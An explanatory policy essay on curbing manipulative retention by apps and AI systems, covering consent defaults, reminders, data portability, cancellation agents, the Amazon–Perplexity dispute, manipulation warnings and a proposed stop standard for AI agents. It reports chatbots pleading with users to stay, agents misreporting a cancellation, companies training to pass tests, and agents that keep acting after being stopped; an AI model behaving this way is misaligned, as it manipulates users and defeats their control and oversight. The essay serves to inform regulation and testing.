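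Companies can weaken a protective default by changing how they ask for consent. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 40 people in which removing the "reject" button from a consent banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Of 680 popular websites that used the most common consent tools, only 11.8% met the minimum requirements that the researchers derived from European law.

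Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Apple designs the prompt, so companies that want people to agree can't hide the button for refusing. Industry estimates of how many people agree range from about a quarter to a half, depending on who is counted. In February 2022 Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. Meta had campaigned against the prompt and had reason to stress the damage, but its investors' worry suggests that the change was more than cosmetic.

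Even so, *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,759 apps before and after the change and found that the average number of tracking tools inside them stayed roughly the same. Some apps got around the prompt by working out an identifier from details of the phone, which broke Apple's rules. Apple also had interests of its own. In March 2025, France's competition authority fined it €150 million for implementing the prompt in a way that the authority thought unfairly burdened other companies.

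A phone maker could enforce a default for notifications in the same way, but it can't control what a chatbot writes inside an app. The app's company would still decide how to ask users to change the defaults there. It could comply with a rule on defaults and still show new users a large button marked "Turn on the full experience", which turns on streaks along with useful features, and ask again after every update.

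The evidence is also about privacy, where most people lose little that they notice by refusing. More people would probably turn autoplay back on, because they would miss it.

### Reminders and time limits

A reminder can help someone who has forgotten a subscription or lost track of time. How much it helps seems to depend on when it arrives. *Message Received?* (Financial Conduct Authority, 2015) found that annual summaries of bank charges in Britain had no effect on what customers paid. Customers who signed up for text alerts or a mobile banking app paid 5% to 8% less in unarranged overdraft charges, and those who signed up for both paid 24% less. A low-balance alert reaches people while they can still move money to avoid a charge.

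The app "one sec" interrupts people at a similar moment, when they open an app they want to use less. It makes them wait briefly, then asks whether they want to continue. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. Users gave up on opening the other app 36% of the time, and by the sixth week they tried to open it 37% less often than in the first. In a further experiment, the option to turn back had the largest effect, while a message encouraging reflection had little.

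These users had installed the app because they wanted to cut down, and Riedel created the app, so the effect on everyone else would probably be smaller. TikTok's experience suggests it could be very small. In October 2024, NPR reported on internal TikTok documents from a Kentucky lawsuit. They described tests of a prompt that appeared after teenagers had used TikTok for 60 minutes in a day. Average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. One of the company's measures of success was whether media coverage of the tool improved public trust in TikTok. TikTok said the lawsuit quoted its documents misleadingly.

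A company that adds such a prompt can truthfully say it offers a time limit, so a regulator should ask how many people stop when they see the prompt.

ChatGPT has suggested breaks during long sessions since August 2025, but there appears to be no published trial of whether people take them. The public health researchers Laestadius and Campos-Castillo (2026) argue in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* that another common reminder, that the chatbot isn't human, could do harm. Users usually know this already, and reminding an isolated person whose only source of support is a chatbot may make them feel even more alone.

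The article is an opinion piece, not an experiment, but the mechanism it describes is plausible. That mechanism applies much less to a message that only shows how long someone has been chatting. A company could test both messages by randomly assigning users to one or the other, then measuring how many stop chatting and how lonely they feel a week later.

A companion could also undermine a compulsory reminder by delivering it in character, for example by writing that it has been told to suggest a break but would miss the user terribly. To prevent this, the notice could appear outside the conversation, in text that the model doesn't write.

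### Taking chats and memories to a rival

Over two years, Ruth's AI assistant has learned that her sister is allergic to nuts and which of her relatives must not sit together. If Ruth switches to a rival, she has to explain all this again. Portability, the ability to take data to another service, would leave her less to explain.

Some of the best evidence on portability comes from phone numbers. Since November 2003, mobile customers in the United States have been able to keep their number when they change company. *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (Park, 2011) found that prices then fell by about 1% for the smallest plans, 5% for medium ones and 7% for the largest. Portability can therefore benefit people who never switch, because companies have to compete harder to keep them.

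Portability doesn't overcome inertia, though. Since 2013, a British service has moved customers' regular payments to a new bank within seven working days. Customers use it to switch only around a million accounts a year, out of tens of millions in the country. An assistant's memory is also much harder to move than a phone number, because there is no common format for it.

EU law gives people a right to receive personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form, and to have it sent directly to another company where this is technically feasible. Regulators interpret this right to cover data recorded while people use a service, but not what the company has inferred about them. An assistant's memory contains both kinds of data. Ruth told hers about the allergy, but it may have inferred that she prefers short answers in the morning.

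In 2026 Anthropic and Google introduced tools for importing this information from rivals. Anthropic's tool provides a prompt that users paste into their old assistant to get a written account of what it has stored about them. They then copy the answer into Claude. Google's tool for Gemini works in a similar way, and can also import a file of past chats.

This needs no agreement between the companies, but the result depends on how fully the old assistant answers. Its maker could instruct it to leave things out. No one seems to have independently measured how much information is carried over, or whether the tools have led more people to switch.

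Companies have a strong reason to build good tools for importing data but little reason to do the same for exports. A company could obey a portability rule by sending an enormous file several days later, without the assistant's memory and in a form that no rival can use. A better test would measure how well the new assistant works after the transfer. An examiner could ask the old assistant twenty questions about Ruth's preferences, move her data, and count how many the new one gets right.

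Portability also has risks. Copying data doesn't delete the original, so Ruth would still have to close her old account. Anyone who gets hold of her phone for a few minutes could ask the assistant for the same summary. A user who moves a companion's memories to a different model may find that the character feels different.

### Sending an agent to cancel

In August 2026 the personal finance company Rocket Money launched Rowan, an AI agent that texts customers when it finds a way to save money and then acts on it, according to PYMNTS's *This AI Agent Ends Subscriptions Without a Phone Call* (2026). PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026) reports that agents can now flag unused subscriptions and cancel them. They could therefore help people who forget about their subscriptions as well as those who struggle with tedious cancellation pages.

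If an agent raised a customer's monthly chance of noticing and cancelling an unwanted subscription from 10% to 80%, the average number of unwanted payments would fall from 9 to 0.25.

To do this, the agent needs to see the customer's payments and probably their email. Bisaha (2026) points out in *AI agents can save you money* that getting the most out of agents means giving up more privacy to technology companies with a mixed record on user data. Privacy settings may not be enough protection. In November 2026, users brought a class action against Perplexity, an AI search company, alleging that a setting that controls access to browsing history in its Comet browser does not work (Chen, 2026, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*). The claim has not been proven.

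The agent also has to get through the cancellation page. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 web tasks, each containing a dark pattern that a careful user could avoid. On the 600 tasks the researchers generated, the agents fell for 60% to 79% of the patterns, compared with 31% for people. When the researchers removed the patterns, the agents completed almost every task.

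Obstruction, the category that includes difficult cancellation, worked best. It succeeded against the agents 86% to 100% of the time and against people 44% of the time.

Other tests had less discouraging results. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that six agents fell for a single dark pattern 41% of the time on average. In *SusBench* (2025), people avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns and the best agent avoided 68.3%.

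People did about equally well in *DECEPTICON* and *SusBench*, so the two studies differ mainly in their results for agents. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 fell for 71% of the generated dark patterns in *DECEPTICON*, while a different GPT-5 agent failed to avoid about 32% of the dark patterns in *SusBench*. The software around the model probably explains part of the gap, and the choice of dark patterns may explain the rest.

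All three tests used models from 2025, but newer models aren't necessarily safer. Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models and longer reasoning made agents more susceptible. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), which tested six models from three providers, also found that more reasoning can make agents more susceptible when a design works by giving them something to think about. A page listing the benefits a customer will lose might be one such design.

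Instructing agents helps somewhat. In experiments by Ersoy and colleagues, step-by-step advice on avoiding a particular dark pattern reduced agents' susceptibility by about 32% on average. Human supervision has mixed effects. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people who supervised an agent avoided more dark patterns, but focused on the agent's chosen path and became less aware of the patterns around it.

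*SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) includes a cancellation test with 288 scenarios across eight services. In the harder scenarios, the agent reaches a page about what the user will lose, with "Keep my benefits" beside "Continue to cancel", much like Amazon's Iliad pages. To pass, it must cancel, avoid disclosing too much in the exit survey and report truthfully what happened. Truthful reporting matters because an agent that accepts a pause and reports a cancellation could leave Ruth worse off than if she had no agent, since she would stop checking her bill.

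The agent's maker has commercial interests too. CERRE warns that an agent run by a merchant may steer customers towards the merchant's own products, and that customers may not be able to tell. Ruth's assistant could cancel her unused subscriptions but never tell her that she hardly uses the assistant itself.

### Amazon's fight with shopping agents

A company can also refuse to deal with an agent. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose optional assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person and for refusing to stop. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon, but an appeals court soon put the order on hold.

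On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled the order. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The federal anti-hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer without permission. Comet runs on the user's machine, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the court held that the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon with the help of a tool.

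The court limited its ruling to hacking law and to how Comet's assistant works with Amazon's site. Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). In September the Ninth Circuit left its decision in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

Amazon then relied more on contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, a day after it began blocking Muse, an assistant Meta had launched that month. The court appears not to have ruled on the amended complaint by early December 2026.

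Amazon has some reasonable concerns. It argues that agents should operate openly and respect a business's decision whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also said Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see people's passwords.

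The dispute is about shopping, but terms that forbid agents could also keep them away from the cancellation page. The August decision might not protect Ruth, because her assistant runs in a data centre and may contact the seller's servers directly. Lawmakers could let a shop refuse an agent's orders but require the shop to accept its cancellations, if the agent identifies itself and can prove that the customer authorised it. California's privacy law already lets people appoint an agent to make certain requests for them, such as telling a company not to sell their data.

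Such a right would need to cover how companies treat agents after accepting them. Otherwise, a company could officially accept agents and then send them to a chatbot that answers every request with another offer.

### Warnings about a manipulative chatbot

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested software that protects users during a conversation without acting for them. Their AI Watchdog is a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat and barks when a separate AI model detects a manipulative reply. In the experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to try ten manipulative tactics.

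People who got no warnings followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time, while those who got warnings they could dismiss followed it 53.7% of the time. In one case, the chatbot promoted a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the one next to it. Half of the people without warnings chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw warnings.

Neither making people write a reply to each warning nor briefing them beforehand produced a statistically clear benefit. But each version had only 30 participants, and those who were briefed followed the steering about 60% of the time, so the study may have been too small to detect a real effect.

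The warnings changed what people chose but didn't make them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Across the experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. Judging by the script, the warnings also appeared on about four harmless replies out of the 28 each person received, so people might start to ignore them after a few weeks.

None of the tasks involved leaving a chatbot, so the result only suggests that a warning might help when a companion pleads with a user to stay. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention SHIELD, a tool that detects manipulative engagement in companions, but its makers tested it on artificial single messages. Any such tool must also read intimate conversations, so it would be safer running on the user's own device. A companion company could block such a tool by offering only a phone app that other software can't read.

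### Duties on the company

Defaults, reminders and helpful software leave the company with the same reasons to hold on to users. A duty of loyalty would limit how far it may act on those reasons. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog (2021) propose that companies should not use people's data or design their products in ways that conflict with the interests of those who trust them. The company that makes Ruth's assistant could still try to keep her by improving the assistant, but it couldn't use what it knows about her lonely evenings to time its notifications.

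Khan and Pozen (2019) criticise a related idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They argue that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a platform that earns money from attention can't easily put users' interests first. They also argue that a duty to users weak enough to be compatible with that business would change little.

Some evidence from finance suggests that a general duty can work. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) compared American states where brokers had to act in their clients' interest with states where they did not. Where brokers had this duty, clients' annuities returned about 0.25 percentage points more a year after adjusting for risk. That is $25 a year on $10,000, a modest gain that adds up over a retirement. Ruth's gain from a conversation is much harder to calculate, so a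 company could publish a loyalty policy and define her interests as whatever keeps her coming back.

Published tests would make the duty easier to check. A regulator could require every large companion service to undergo a test of 200 goodbyes, like De Freitas and colleagues', after each major update and publish the results. If none of the 200 replies is manipulative, the regulator could be 95% confident that the rate under the test conditions is below 1.5%.

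A company could train its chatbot to respond well only to the phrases in the test, so the tester should keep the phrases secret and vary them. Some of the accounts should have months of conversation history, because a companion may plead harder with long-term users. The test should include a second attempt to leave as well as the first.

Limits on training would address the problem closer to its source. For example, a narrow rule could forbid companies from rewarding a model for anything a user does after saying goodbye. This would remove the most direct way of teaching a chatbot to delay people who want to leave, while making it only slightly less useful.

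However, a model can learn much the same behaviour from thumbs-up ratings or return visits. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, filtering the training data replaced one kind of manipulation with another. A company could also rename its retention target "satisfaction". Outsiders can test a chatbot's replies much more easily than they can inspect its training, though training records would help a regulator find out why a chatbot failed.

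Regulators have restricted emotional lures before. Chen and Hiniker describe how the dating company Match Group used notifications such as "someone likes you" to draw people back or sell them subscriptions. A permanent FTC order now restricts the company's deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures and simpler cancellation. The order covers only particular practices, so the company can still look for other ways to bring people back.

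### A stop standard for AI agents

No regulator appears to have adopted a testable standard for stopping a personal AI agent. The version below combines published ideas, taking the safe halt from the EU's AI Act, the observed test runs from *AgentStripes* and the truthful report from *SovereignPA-Bench*. It also draws on OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), which recommends that users always be able to shut an agent down gracefully and take away its access.

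- Reach: the user can stop every running task from any device on which they can sign in, including a borrowed one, without installing an app or asking the agent.
- Time: the company states a limit, such as five seconds, after which the agent starts no new action. A separate system enforces the limit, so it doesn't depend on the model understanding a message.
- Permissions: the same control suspends the agent's access to mailboxes, payments and files, and cancels anything scheduled to start later. Access returns only when the user chooses to restore it, one account at a time if they prefer.
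- Report: the agent's maker promptly shows what the agent did, what it left unfinished and what the user can still undo, drawing on a record that the model can't edit.

The time limit would have made a real difference to Ruth. Suppose her assistant sends an email every four seconds and has eight left when she presses the button. At most two more go out if the stop works within five seconds, but all eight do if it takes a minute.

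A tester could run the agent on a mailbox and payment account they control, press stop at random moments and count the actions that begin after the time allowed for stopping. If there were no late actions in 300 attempts, the tester could be 95% confident that the stop fails less than about 1% of the time in those conditions. The test should include tasks that the agent has passed to other agents, since stopping only the main agent could leave the others running.

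A company could still defeat the purpose by defining a single "action" so broadly that it covers all fourteen emails, or by making it so tedious to reconnect a mailbox that people avoid the button. A standard would need to limit how much one action can include and require that restoring access be about as easy as granting it was.

Stopping an agent immediately is sometimes the wrong response. If it has cancelled one restaurant booking but not yet made another, stopping leaves the group without a reservation. If it is moving files and has deleted originals before checking the copies, stopping could lose data. A robot that cuts its power while holding something heavy may drop it. For steps like these, the company could list in advance what the agent must finish or reverse, set a maximum time for each, and show the user a countdown. The agent should start nothing else during that time.

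Chatbots need a similar exception. If someone says goodbye in a way that suggests they may kill themselves, a rule that forbids any further reply could do serious harm. The chatbot should be able to offer a crisis line and encourage the person to contact someone they trust. An examiner can check that these replies appear only when there are signs of danger, and that they direct the person to human help instead of asking them to stay.
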